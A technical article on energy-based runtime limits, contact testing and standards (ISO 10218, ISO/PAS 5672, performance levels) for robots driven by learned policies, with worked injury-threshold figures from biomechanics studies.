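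An unknown payload also makes a force limit inaccurate if the limit relies on measured force. The 3 kg object weighs 29 N, and a controller that doesn't account for this weight treats it as an outside force pulling the robot's hand down. When the robot presses down on a person's hand, the weight partly cancels the upward contact force in the measurement, so a robot set to stop at 140 N would stop only at about 169 N. When the robot presses upward, the weight adds to the measured force and the robot stops too early.

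The energy tank is more reliable here, because motor work is calculated as torque times rotation, which doesn't involve mass. If the policy has to lift the extra weight, the tank empties early, which is a useful warning. But a 3 kg object on a shelf half a metre above the bench has 14.7 J of potential energy, which the arm can gain on the way down without drawing anything from the tank.

### An outside push

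A push breaks the assumption that the arm gets all its energy from its motors. Someone who pushes the arm with 20 N over 20 cm does 4 J of work on it. A tank that tracks only motor work leaves this energy out of its total. The robot remains passive because the energy came from outside, but the arm can still carry much of it into a second person. A tank that also deducts the energy of pushes needs an estimate of the outside force.

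The kinetic-energy cap removes some of the added energy, but a steady push that the controller doesn't account for can still keep the arm's energy above the cap. Suppose the cap is 0.13 J, the filter's γ is 50 per second, and someone pushes steadily with 17 N on the robot's hand, which has an effective mass of 5.5 kg. The push supplies about 5 W, so by the formula from Califano and colleagues, the energy settles 5 / 50 = 0.1 J above the cap, at 0.23 J. If the robot's hand traps a person's hand against the bench at that energy, the impact force in ISO's model is 186 N, rather than the 140 N it would be at the cap.

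How hard the robot pushes back depends on its policy's training. A torque clamp limits the force the motors can add, but it doesn't remove the energy the arm already has.

### A sensor or timing fault

One failed sensor can disable two runtime limits, the kinetic-energy filter and the energy tank. The filter calculates power as torque times joint speed. If the speed reading freezes at zero, the calculated power is zero for any torque, and the filter passes every command. The tank calculates work as torque times the change in joint angle, so it stops draining if the angle reading freezes. Many arms derive joint speed from the angle readings, so on those arms a single frozen sensor can cause both failures, and the two limits are not independent safeguards against it.

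A clamp on motor torque doesn't need the joint angle, so it can still limit the force when the angle reading is wrong. On its own, though, it lets a lot of energy build up, because a steady 30 N over half a metre does 15 J of work. Arms with a second angle sensor on each joint can compare the two readings and stop when they disagree.

Smaller errors also matter because energy depends on the square of speed. If a speed sensor reads 10% too low, the real energy can be 23% above the cap. Random noise is easier to handle. Califano and colleagues limited how much the speed estimate could change between readings, based on the arm's maximum acceleration plus a 20% margin. This limits the effect of a single wild reading without adding delay, but it won't detect a frozen sensor.

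Timing faults affect every limit that the controller recalculates in each cycle. Suppose the control loop pauses for a tenth of a second while the motors keep applying the last command, a force of 30 N on a 3 kg hand. The hand goes from rest to 1 m/s and gains 1.5 J before the controller can react. A timer in the motor electronics can prevent most of this energy gain by braking the arm when no fresh command arrives, as long as it runs independently of the paused computer.

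### An unfamiliar surface

The best evidence that randomised training can carry over to new conditions comes from a simulated moon robot. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with an arm to bring its gripper to target positions. During training they varied the ground's friction and the robot's body mass, the latter by up to 5 kg in either direction. They trained the robot only on rigid ground but tested it on ground that gave way under its feet.

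Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues enforced the constraints with the method of Chane-Sane and colleagues, which scales down the current and later rewards after a violation. The method would also scale down an effort penalty, so the robot would be penalized less for effort when it breaks a limit. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore gave the robot a bonus for low power instead, so that a violation could only reduce its total reward.

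In 5,000 ten-second episodes on easy terrain, the robot never fell, never touched anything except with its feet, and never exceeded the limit on foot impacts. It did sometimes exceed the limits that training treated as soft. The table gives the percentage of time that it exceeded each one, along with the results for a policy trained without the soft constraints.

| Soft limit | With soft constraints | Without soft constraints |
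|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Leg position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Foot slip | 2.52% | 4.27% |

On steep hills, the robot exceeded the speed limit 15.14% of the time. The limit conflicted with the task, because the robot could reach the farthest targets, 2.5 m away, in ten seconds only by moving at the 0.25 m/s limit throughout. When a policy can't satisfy both a soft constraint and the task, training may favour the task.

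These results are good, but they don't guarantee safety. Even with no serious violations in 5,000 episodes, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,700. A robot that ran such episodes back to back would complete 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so it could still have one or two serious violations per shift. The study doesn't give violation rates on rigid ground, so the effect of the soft ground alone is unknown. It also didn't constrain the torque or speed of the arm's joints, leaving those limits to the low-level controller.

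For a fixed arm, runtime limits don't depend on the surface it touches. The surface behind a person does matter, because a hand can be clamped against steel, whereas a soft cushion lets it give way. A legged robot can also fall. If a 30 kg humanoid slips and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, it gains about 150 J from gravity, regardless of how much energy remains in its energy tank.

### An unfamiliar instruction

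In *SafeVLA*, the constrained policy kept much of its caution when conditions changed. With new colours, lighting and materials all at once, the average cost of finding an object rose from 1.85 to 3.21. Changing colours alone raised the cost of picking up an object from 0.37 to 1.82. For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy with a reward penalty for each violation. It had higher costs in familiar scenes than the constrained policy had under any of the visual changes. (The penalty was for safety violations, so the result doesn't show how an effort penalty would perform.)

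The robot then received new goals and unfamiliar instructions that made success almost impossible. The constrained policy averaged 2.20 violations, while a policy trained only for the task averaged 71.68, largely because it kept colliding with things. The constrained policy tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop. These results are encouraging, but the counts don't measure how hard each contact was.

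*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found more modest effects in VLAs trained on safe demonstrations without a constraint. Its simulated household tasks have rules such as closing a jar before lifting it. The table shows results for π0.5, with 600 runs in each condition. Because a robot that does nothing breaks no rules, the violation rate covers only runs in which the robot touched a task object.

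| Condition | Runs that broke a rule | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20.9% | 29.8% |
| Target object recoloured | 22.9% | 23.7% |
| Instruction rephrased | 25.4% | 26.5% |
| Objects moved | 25.6% | 26.3% |
| Different room | 24.5% | 21.8% |

Violations were already common in familiar conditions, and the increases were small enough that chance could explain part of them. Some tasks changed more than the average. In the jar tasks, rephrasing the instruction without changing its meaning raised the violation rate from 39% to 58%. The same kind of violation occurred on a real arm, but across 12 matched conditions the simulated violation rates had almost no correlation with the real ones (0.09). The simulated rates in this section are therefore poor predictors of how often a real robot will break a rule.

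No runtime limit takes the instruction as an input, so the same bound applies whether the robot is told to "wipe the table" or given a sentence the model can't interpret. The robot may still fail at the task or empty an energy tank sized for a different task, and an instruction can also lead to harm that takes very little energy.

### When the limit gets in the way

Hard limits do slow robots down, and a common objection is that they make robots too slow to be worth using. Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot could meet the standards by staying switched off. By their figures, a Panda that must always allow for a clamped face can move at only about 6% of the average speed it could use near a chest or back that is free to recoil. Some apparent safety in learned policies also comes from inactivity. Without further training, the VLAs that Peng and colleagues tested broke no rule in 78–83%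 of runs, but they completed fewer than 2% of the tasks. In at least half of the runs without a violation, they never touched a task object.

A second objection is that stopping can be dangerous. Locked joints can keep someone trapped, an arm that brakes hard can spill hot liquid, and a walking robot may need a quick step to avoid falling on someone. A kinetic-energy cap is less of a problem because the arm can still move away slowly, and a directional cap doesn't restrict retreat at all. For a walking robot, a strict cap on the whole body could prevent that quick step and cause a fall, so it makes more sense to cap the arms and keep people out of the area where the body could fall.

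The usual reply to both objections is that limits can adapt, for example by rising when the robot could hit only a chest or back that is free to recoil. This would recover much of the lost speed, but the limit would then depend on perception. If a recognition system misses one head in 1,000 and people lean toward the robot 100 times a shift, the robot will use the wrong limit about once every ten shifts. At 1 m/s, ISO's model predicts a force of about 430 N on a head that is free to recoil.

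The misses may also cluster in the scenes where the policy is least reliable. *SEVI* (2026) describes a robot that inserts a USB plug while a learned safety critic estimates the risk. The researchers added new objects and rearranged the cables without changing the task or the definition of safety. They measured how far the critic's internal representation of each scene lay from its training data, relative to the normal spread. The average distance was about 1.2 for familiar scenes and over 8.5 for the changed ones. Minor changes to a scene can therefore take a safety component far outside its training, although a large distance doesn't prove that the critic's estimates were wrong.

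Learned safeguards can still help. The filter that Kwon and colleagues used for unseen patients relied on learned models, and it worked better than the policies alone. The danger is in letting such a system relax a limit. An engineer can instead start from the strict limit and let learned perception only lower it, for example when a camera detects someone carrying a child. To raise the limit, the controller would need a signal from a simpler, safety-rated device, such as a laser scanner that checks whether anything has entered the area. The robot then works at full speed in an empty area and slows down for a person, a trolley or a cardboard box. Slowing down for boxes wastes some time, but the strict limit applies even when the system fails to recognise a person.

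## Checking for harm that energy does not measure

Even an energy limit that holds in every situation protects people only from harm that grows with energy. A robot can push a blade into someone's hand, or give them the wrong tablets, with less energy than it needs to lift a cup of coffee. A strict cap also forbids some fast movements that would hurt nobody. An engineer should therefore go through the robot's tasks twice, first to find low-energy actions that could cause harm and then to find harmless movements that need high energy.

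| Event | Mechanical energy | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting 1 g of the wrong medicine by half a metre | 0.005 J | Poisoning |
| Pressing a switch with 5 N over 2 mm | 0.01 J | Depends on what the switch starts |
| Pushing a sharp blade 1 cm into skin with 5 N | 0.05 J | Stab wound |
| Opening the gripper on a 2 kg tool, one metre above a foot | Almost none from the motors, 20 J from gravity | Bruised or broken foot |
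| Throwing a 50 g foam ball at 10 m/s | 2.5 J | Usually none |
| Pulling back a 3 kg hand at 2 m/s | 6 J | None if nobody is behind it |

A kinetic-energy cap of 0.13 J, the value for a bench where the arm could trap someone's hand, allows the first four events and forbids the last two.

### Edges, points and blades

A force of 65 N, ISO's limit for the face, produces 65 N/cm² over an area of 1 cm². Over 1 mm² it produces 6,500 N/cm², which is 59 times the pressure limit. With a 1 mm² tip, the robot could press with only 1.1 N before exceeding that limit. By ISO's method, the 5.545 kg arm would have to approach a clamped face at less than 2 mm/s. That is too slow for useful work, so lowering the energy cap is not a practical way to protect people from a sharp point.

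Zanella and colleagues illustrate the problem with a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy. The needle concentrates the energy, producing a pressure above 1,000 N/cm² and sharp pain, while the ball spreads it out, producing less than 50 N/cm² and dull pain or none.

A sharp blade can penetrate skin with little force. *A combined experimental and numerical study of stab-penetration forces* (2020) collects earlier measurements on human cadavers, which range from under 5 N for a sharp blade to 35–55 N in another study. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, cite higher averages of 76.5 N for bare skin and 173.2 N through three layers of clothing. The bare-skin average is still well below the 140 N that ISO allows on a trapped hand. If a blade meets a steady 5 N of resistance, an arm with 0.13 J of kinetic energy can drive it in 2.6 cm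 before stopping, without further push from the motors.

Haddadin's team at the German Aerospace Center later tested this with a 14 kg robot arm. According to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*, they fitted the arm with a scalpel, a kitchen knife, scissors, a steak knife and a screwdriver, and programmed it to stab a block of silicone and a dead animal's leg. In a test at 0.25 m/s, where the arm did not react to the collision, the kitchen knife went 35 mm into the silicone and the force reached 220 N.

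If the force rose evenly, that stab took almost 4 J of work. A 3 kg hand moving at 0.25 m/s has only 0.09 J of kinetic energy, so nearly all the work came from the motors, which kept pushing toward a target 8 cm deep. A kinetic-energy cap would have done little to prevent it. But the stab lasted at least 0.14 s, so a loop running 1,000 times a second could have checked the force at least 140 times. Stopping at a low measured force can make a stab much shallower, though a very sharp blade may already be through the skin when the sensor registers 5 N.

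Robots carry objects with corners and edges more often than they carry knives. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kg on clamped pig toes and chicken drumsticks at 0.2 to 2 m/s. They fitted the weights with a metal wedge, a pointed corner or a 1.5 mm sheet, and ran 468 tests. When the corner cut the skin, the force averaged 496 N on pig toes and 78 N on drumsticks. The value for a human hand is probably in between, because slaughterhouses heat pig skin, which toughens it, and chicken skin is thinner than the skin on the back of a human hand. A corner might therefore cut a trapped hand even if the force stays under 140 N.

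A robot arm then struck pig toes against a wall, using a pose with low effective mass. It carried a screwdriver at 0.1 m/s (about 0.008 J) and an electronics board at 0.2 m/s (0.04 J). The 29 contacts left 21 imprints but no cuts or deeper injuries. This is encouraging for slow work with tools, but 29 contacts are too few to rule out a cut rate of one in ten.

A hand that can recoil tolerates more energy than a clamped one. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, struck pig feet 1,080 times with glancing blows. One pendulum represented the robot and another the person's arm. The thresholds for cuts and abrasions were 0.78 J for the corner, 1.10 J for the sheet and 2.68 J for the wedge. The lowest energy they tested with the corner was about 0.7 J, so its true threshold may be lower. Blows that land squarely cause injury at less than half the energy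 of glancing ones. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) calls the results for clamped hands an excellent basis for safety even when the hand is free to move, but notes that applying them can slow the robot more than necessary.

The threshold for the wedge is more than three times the one for the corner, although both are made of the same metal. Kirschner and colleagues warn that their figures apply only to contacts of similar size, because injury depends on energy density, the energy per unit of area. Haddadin and colleagues cite 2.52 J/cm² as the density at which a blunt blow injures tissue. If a person's body absorbed all 1.5 J from the moving arm in the first section, the density would be 1.5 J/cm² over a 1 cm² contact, which is below that figure, and 3 J/cm² over a 0.5 cm² contact, which is above it. Haddadin and colleagues also cite about 100 J as enough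 to scrape the skin, but all 50 abrasions in the pig tests happened below 19 J. A threshold in joules can therefore be badly wrong when the shape changes.

For a fixed tool, an engineer can measure the shape and set a speed to match. *On Making Robots Understand Safety* describes a supervisor program that does this by combining medical injury data with the effective mass, speed and shape at each possible point of contact. This is harder with a learned policy, because the shape changes whenever the robot picks something up. A cap that suits a padded gripper is too high once the policy grasps a pair of scissors. The practical safeguards are mechanical: a sheath or spring-loaded guard over the tip, a holder that the robot can release only at the workpiece, and no loose blades within reach. Where a bare tip is unavoidable, the controller also needs a low force threshold, and the layout has to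 keep hands and faces away from the tip.

### Slow clamping and long contact

An arm that presses without moving has no kinetic energy and drains no energy tank. A limit on joint torque helps, but the force it permits depends on the arm's pose. For an arm with two links of equal length L, an elbow torque τ can push the hand outward with a force of

F = τ / (L·sin(φ/2))

where φ is the angle by which the elbow is bent from straight. With 0.4 m links and a torque limit of 50 N·m, the force is 250 N at a bend of 60°, about 1,430 N at 10° and more than 7,000 N at 2°. The arm works like a toggle clamp, turning a modest torque into a huge force over a very short distance.

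Haddadin and colleagues analysed this case for a lightweight arm pressing slowly on an upper jaw that can't move. They assumed a fracture force of 660 N and a bone stiffness of 100 N/mm, so breaking the jaw takes only 2.2 J of work. The arm could break it if contact began within about 27 cm of full stretch. When the arm stopped at 5% of its maximum torque, this range shrank to about 2 cm. An engineer can exclude that range with a position limit, which they say removes little useful workspace. The force check should therefore use the force at the hand, or recalculate the torque limit for each pose.

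Energy limits also don't account for how long contact lasts or how often it happens. ISO's pressure limits come from tests that stopped pressing when pain began, so they don't cover pressure that lasts an hour. A steady force such as the 9 N left over in the directional-cap test may be harmless for a few seconds, but prolonged pressure on a small area can restrict blood flow. If an arm taps a worker's wrist 500 times a shift at 0.05 J per tap, every tap can pass the energy check while the wrist becomes sore. A timer on measured contact force and a count of contacts per shift cover both cases, but their limits have to come from occupational medicine rather than ISO's table.

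### Head-injury measures and fracture energy

Car-safety engineers judge blows to the head mainly by acceleration. The head injury criterion (HIC) is the highest value, over any short interval from t₁ to t₂, of

(t₂ − t₁) · a^2.5

where a is the head's average acceleration in multiples of gravity and time is in seconds. A head that undergoes 50 g for 3 milliseconds scores 53. In the rating scale that Haddadin and colleagues used, a score of 650 corresponds to a 5% risk of serious injury.

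They measured HIC in impacts with industrial robots. The largest weighed 2,350 kg and had an effective mass of 1,870 kg. At 2 m/s it had 3,740 J of kinetic energy, yet its HIC was in the lowest injury band. Even at 3.7 m/s, the estimated risk of serious injury was only 3.6%. A free head is much lighter than the robot and quickly reaches its speed, so extra robot mass hardly makes the impact more severe. Likewise, in ISO's spring model, the tissue of a free 4.4 kg head absorbs at most 8.8 J at 2 m/s, however heavy the robot is.

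A low HIC score doesn't mean that the face is safe. In simulations by Haddadin and colleagues, heavy robots broke most facial bones at 0.5 to 1 m/s, while the forehead withstood impacts at up to about 2 m/s. When the head was clamped, even the lightweight arm broke the upper jaw at 2 m/s, though not at 1 m/s. They conclude that HIC and similar criteria are the wrong measures for robot injuries.

HIC also misses many injuries inside the skull. *Why Most Traumatic Brain Injuries are Not Caused by Linear Acceleration* argues that straight-line acceleration predicts skull fractures but not most brain injuries, which depend more on head rotation. Another measure, head impact power, estimates the power a blow needs to cause concussion. Zanella and colleagues mention related work in which injury severity rises with the rate of energy transfer. These measures suit crash tests with an instrumented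 dummy, but a controller can't use them directly because the head's acceleration isn't known before the impact.

Energy is a better measure for broken bone. *Bioengineering approaches to dynamic impact analysis for cranial fracture interpretation in archaeology* found that absorbed energy tracked the speed of a blow more consistently than peak force did. When a skull breaks, the peak force reflects the strength of the bone, so a harder blow doesn't necessarily raise it. In *Skull biomechanics*, Van Lierde, Depreitere and colleagues (2010) pressed slowly on the foreheads of four skulls, which absorbed 3.95 J on average before breaking at 1,975 N. For the base of the skull, *Mechanisms of basilar skull fracture* reports an average of 13.0 J from three specimens, with a load of about 4,300 N.

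An arm capped at 0.13 J has about a thirtieth of the energy that broke the average forehead in the slow tests, so it is very unlikely to fracture an adult skull unless its motors keep pushing. But the data come from dead tissue and small samples, and they don't show when a living person feels pain or bruises. The reported energy is also what the bone absorbed, which can be much less than the energy of the striking object. The face is weaker than the forehead. In one set of tests that *A Review of the Compressive Stiffness of the Human Head* summarises, cheekbones broke at 1,737 N on average and foreheads at 4,715 N. An engineer can use fracture energy to confirm that a cap excludes the worst injuries, but should still set the cap from the lower pain limits.

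### Harm without a forceful contact

Tipping a cup of hot water takes a fraction of a joule of mechanical work. But a quarter of a litre of water at 90 °C holds about 58,000 J more heat than it would at skin temperature, and no controller in the earlier sections counts heat. A released load is similar because gravity supplies the energy after the robot lets go. Choosing the wrong switch or medicine can also cause harm, even if the robot moves perfectly.

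*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoid robots into twelve types. A cap on limb energy most directly addresses arm or torso strikes, leg swings and pinches during handovers, which account for 37 of the events (29%). Another 11 involved dropped objects, nine involved tools, and eight startled the person. These counts don't give accident rates, but they suggest that an energy limit covers only part of the problem.

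Researchers now test whether the models that control robots can recognise such hazards. They call safety that depends on what things are and what they are for "semantic safety". *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, a large collection of test cases for these models. It also describes a way to use real-world data to generate "constitutions", which are written rules that steer the robot's behaviour. The best alignment rate with generated rules was 84.3%, higher than with human-written rules or none, but about one answer in six was still wrong. The test cases are not a sample of ordinary work, so the figure doesn't predict how often a robot would make a dangerous choice.

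*EmbodiSafety* (2026) lists a second version, ASIMOV v2, alongside benchmarks such as SafeAgentBench, IS-Bench and HomeSafeBench. Together they test whether a model perceives danger, plans safely, reduces risks during a procedure and finds hazards by exploring. *EmbodiSafety* argues that many tests focus too narrowly on one aspect, such as whether the model accepts or refuses an instruction. If a child walks in while a robot is carrying a pan of hot oil, the robot has to hold the pan level, keep its distance and find somewhere safe to put it down. Refusing would not remove the danger, and a model that scores well on refusals may never have practised these steps.

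For these hazards, the extra check is a set of rules on actions, enforced outside the model. The gripper may open only when a force sensor shows that something else is carrying the load. The robot may carry hot liquid only in a closed container. It may press only the switches on a list, and may hand over medicine only after a scanner has matched the barcode to the prescription and a person has confirmed it. These rules are narrow and make the robot less versatile, but a barcode or a weight reading doesn't depend on the camera and network that may have misjudged the scene. Enforcing a broader rule, such as "never hand a child anything dangerous", takes a model that recognises both the child and the danger, and those models still make mistakes.

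### When cutting the power causes the harm

An ordinary robot arm can respond to a serious fault by cutting motor power and engaging its brakes, but a balancing robot needs its motors to stay upright. A 60 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor has a potential energy of 60 × 9.81 × 0.9 = 530 J, about 4,000 times the 0.13 J cap. It has that energy even when it is standing still with zero kinetic energy.

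Most of a standing robot's potential energy goes into a fall, though some remains because the centre of mass ends up somewhat above the floor. If a 1.8 m robot toppled like a stiff, uniform pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. Starting from a lean of 5°, the fall would take about 1.3 s. A walking adult who was paying attention could step aside in that time, but someone sitting or looking the other way might not. Falls onto a person are the most common type of event in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, with 18 of the 126. Control or power faults account for seven more, and stopping or restarting for six.

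A safe stop for such a robot therefore has to be a movement. The robot can crouch or kneel while its motors still work, and cut the power only when it is stable. If it first lowers its centre of mass to 0.4 m, its potential energy falls from 530 J to 235 J. That is still far too much energy to land on a person, so the robot also needs a keep-out area at least as wide as it is tall. It also needs a power reserve that can complete the crouch if the main supply fails. If a fall is already under way, the controller can bend the legs and turn the body away from people. A learned policy may do this well, but an engineer can't rely on it in situations outside its training, which is when falls are most likely. The keep-out area is the stronger safeguard because it protects people even if the controller fails to direct the fall.

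When work began on a standard for these robots, no finished standard covered them. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that actively balance, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of mobility, and the one for personal care robots doesn't apply to industrial settings. ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap and covers legged, wheeled and other self-balancing machines. It was a working draft in June 2025. A project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026, and by mid-2026 a committee was reviewing a later draft.

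The standard, which ISO has not yet published, applies to industrial environments, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home. According to DIN, the German standards body, it also excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids. A manufacturer whose balancing robot carries such a load will have to assess the combination separately.

### High energy that hurts nobody

The second pass through the tasks is a search for movements that would make people safer but that an energy cap forbids. If someone's head moves toward the robot's hand at 0.5 m/s and the hand retreats at the same speed, the relative speed is zero and there is no impact. With an effective mass of 5.545 kg, the retreating hand has 0.69 J of kinetic energy, about 25 times the cap for a clamped face. If the hand stayed still to keep within the cap, the head would hit it with a force of about 210 N.

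Speed also helps when the robot has to get a dangerous object away from someone. At 0.13 J, a 3 kg hand moves at 0.29 m/s and takes about a third of a second to pull a hot tool back 10 cm. At 2 m/s, the same move would take a twentieth of a second, not counting the time to accelerate.

But retreat is harmless only if the way is clear. Pulling the hand back can drive the elbow into someone behind the robot or pinch a person's fingers between two links. If the gripper has caught a sleeve, a fast retreat drags the person's arm with it. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, treats the reaction to an unforeseen collision as a separate decision that must account for risks to people, other robots and the robot itself. A cautious rule for a learned policy would allow higher energy only along the path the arm has just travelled, for a short distance, and only if a rated sensor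 shows that nobody has moved into it. The force sensor should stay active during the retreat to detect a caught sleeve or finger.

Distance and padding can also make high energy acceptable. An arm that swings a heavy part inside an empty enclosure may carry hundreds of joules without putting anyone at risk. Haddadin and colleagues found that a soft covering reduced impacts effectively, but more flexible joints did not lower the force of fast, hard impacts. A padded robot may be safe at an energy that would be too high for a bare one. But padding protects people only where it covers the robot, so it doesn't justify a higher energy cap for an uncovered tool.

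### Why energy should still come first

Energy still deserves priority despite these gaps. Unlike most of the other checks, an energy cap works without recognising a person, an object or an instruction. A low cap also makes the other checks easier, because a slow arm gives force sensors time to react and people time to move. An arm that fails the energy check needs a lower speed, padding or separation from people before anyone checks how it handles switches and medicines.

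*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) applies such a screen to a factory robot with learned control. The researchers calculated an upper bound on the arm's total kinetic energy and compared it with the limits for hands, arms and torso. The robot met these limits at 70% of its normal speed. They left out the head and face because the robot worked between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, below the head of an average standing person. The robot would have had to slow to about 43% of its normal speed to meet the limit for the face as well.

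The screen covered only the contacts on its list, and a worker who bends down can bring their face below 1.2 m. A list of objects can be incomplete too, so each time the robot gets a new tool, load or kind of instruction, someone has to check again what it could touch, drop, spill or switch on, even if the arm moves exactly as before and its energy hasn't changed.

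## Testing the finished robot and documenting the claim

Before people work beside the robot, someone has to make it strike and squeeze a measuring device, then compare the readings with what a human body can tolerate. The usual procedure relies on the engineer knowing which movements the robot will make. Nobody knows this for a learned policy, which affects both the tests and the claim they can support.

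### From a list of contacts to a reading

The engineer first lists the foreseeable contacts, noting which part of the arm, gripper or workpiece could touch which part of a person, from what direction, and whether the person could move away. For example, a robot arm that lowers parts into a metal tray could trap a person's hand against the rim or bump a person's upper arm that is free to recoil. ISO's current limits allow 140 N and 190 N/cm² on the trapped hand, and 300 N and 380 N/cm² on the upper arm.

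ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to measure the force and pressure when a professional robot, in industry or services, touches a person. It doesn't cover how to find the contacts, so any contact the engineer misses won't be measured. The measuring device typically imitates the body with a spring for the stiffness of the body part (75 N/mm for a hand) and a soft pad for the skin. One sensor typically records force over time, and another records how the pressure is spread.

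For a trapped body part, the engineer fixes the device in place and drives the robot into it. For a free one, the device has to recoil, or the engineer can use a fixed device and convert the reading. In the spring model from the section on setting limits, the conversion multiplies the reading by

√(mH / (mR + mH))

where mH is the effective mass of the body part and mR that of the robot. With a 0.6 kg hand and a 5.545 kg robot, a fixed reading of 400 N becomes 125 N. But if the robot's effective mass in that pose is really 3 kg, the correct result is 163 N. Overestimating the robot's mass is cautious when calculating a speed limit, but here it makes the contact look gentler than it is.

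Each test should use the highest speed the safety settings allow, the heaviest load and the pose with the largest effective mass. The engineer repeats each test several times and keeps the highest reading. The first peak in force and the force that remains afterwards must both be within their limits. If either is too high, the engineer slows the robot, lowers its force limit or adds padding, then measures again.

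Passing the test doesn't cover everything that happens in a collision. ISO's specification leaves out friction and shearing. *RIA TR R15.806-2018*, an American technical report on the same kind of test, excludes forces from the person's own movement, according to its StandICT.eu catalogue entry. So the result doesn't apply to someone who leans quickly into the arm.

### Why calculation doesn't settle it

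ISO's speed formula leaves out any push from the motors. For a trapped hand and a 5.545 kg robot at about 0.22 m/s, it predicts a peak of 140 N, which arrives 14 milliseconds after contact. If the motors push with a steady force Fm during that time, the peak becomes

F = Fm + √(Fm² + k·mR·v²)

where k is the stiffness of the tissue and v the speed at contact. A controller with a virtual spring of 300 N/m pushes with 50 N when its target is 17 cm ahead of the hand. With that push, the peak rises from 140 to 199 N, and the robot would have to slow to 0.12 m/s to get back to 140 N. A collision detector that takes 20 milliseconds to react can't reduce this peak at all, though it can shorten the squeeze that follows.

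An engineer could keep adding terms to the model for flexible joints, controller delays and the shape of the padding, but would need good values for all of them. A measurement includes these effects automatically. Calculation is still necessary, because nobody can measure every pose and the model shows which poses are likely to be worst.

### The application, not the arm

ISO (2025) moved most of ISO/TS 15066, the source of the contact limits, into ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation for a particular use. Both parts apply only to workplaces that exclude the public and where the people are working adults.

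The new edition doesn't use the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be validated as collaborative. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, an application now includes the robot with its gripper or tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment. An arm that passes the contact test with a padded gripper and foam parts may fail it with a screwdriver, so a manufacturer's label on the arm can't replace the test.

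The edition also divides robots into two classes. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives the conditions for Class I: moving parts of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm/s and a maximum force of at most 50 N. These limits apply to what the arm can physically do without any safety function restricting it. A powerful arm under a strict energy cap is therefore still Class II, like most industrial robots.

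Class I doesn't guarantee harmless contact either. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that 50 N over 0.5 cm² gives 100 N/cm², which is below every pain limit from the Mainz study but more than three times the 30 N/cm² that Behrens and Pliske recommend for a clamped face. Impact forces may exceed 50 N. By ISO's method, a robot with 10 kg of moving parts has an effective mass of 5 kg, and at 250 mm/s the spring model predicts about 150 N on a trapped hand. The 50 N condition concerns clamping force, a term that Ferraro and colleagues say the standard doesn't clearly define.

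The limits are under revision. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists ISO 15066-1, on "biomechanical thresholds and data", as the planned replacement for ISO/TS 15066. The new standard's title covers contact with moving machine parts as well as robots. If the new values follow the lower thresholds in recent studies, a robot that barely passes today could fail. An engineer who keeps the full force and pressure recordings can check them against the new limits without repeating every test.

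### How reliable the limit has to be

A limit protects people only if the hardware and software that enforce it work when needed. A safety function, such as a speed limit or a protective stop, is one whose failure would increase the risk to people. Its performance level (PL) grades how reliably the control system carries it out, on a scale from a to e. Each grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, which are failures that would leave the function unable to act. The grade also depends on the system's design and on how its developers prevent software mistakes. The table applies the ranges in ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines the grades, to 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year.

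| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failures per year among 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10–100 | 20–200 |
| b | 3–10 | 6–20 |
| c | 1–3 | 2–6 |
| d | 0.1–1 | 0.2–2 |
| e | 0.01–0.1 | 0.02–0.2 |

Such a failure hurts someone only if the policy also does something dangerous while a person is in the way. But the grade doesn't depend on whether the engineer chose the right limit. A PL e function with a 10 J limit very reliably enforces that limit, even if 10 J is too high to be safe.

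The previous edition required every robot safety function to meet PL d and to keep working after any single fault. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new edition largely drops this rule. Part 2 instead suggests a level for each function, such as PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop or a reduced-speed limit. A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

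Ferraro and colleagues say that the robot's Class II functions still need PL d, but a simpler design is now acceptable if it has fewer than 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours. Class I functions need only PL b, which a single channel without monitoring can reach. This lower level can limit the rating of combined functions. For example, if a protective stop needs both a PL b stop in the robot and a PL c stop in the gripper, and their exact failure rates are unknown, the combination is rated no higher than PL b.

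### Would a research filter qualify?

The energy tanks and barrier filters in the earlier sections almost certainly wouldn't qualify as PL d safety functions in their published form. They run as ordinary control software, usually with one set of joint readings and one inertia model. Nobody has established how often the sensor and timing faults described earlier would disable them. The mathematical proofs don't help, because they assume the code runs on time with correct readings, and a performance level depends on how often that assumption fails.

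Nothing in the mathematics prevents a certified version. An energy monitor would be easier to certify than a filter because it doesn't have to calculate a corrected torque. Two independent channels could each calculate the arm's kinetic energy from their own sensors, assuming the heaviest permitted load. The robot would stop if either result was too high or the two disagreed.

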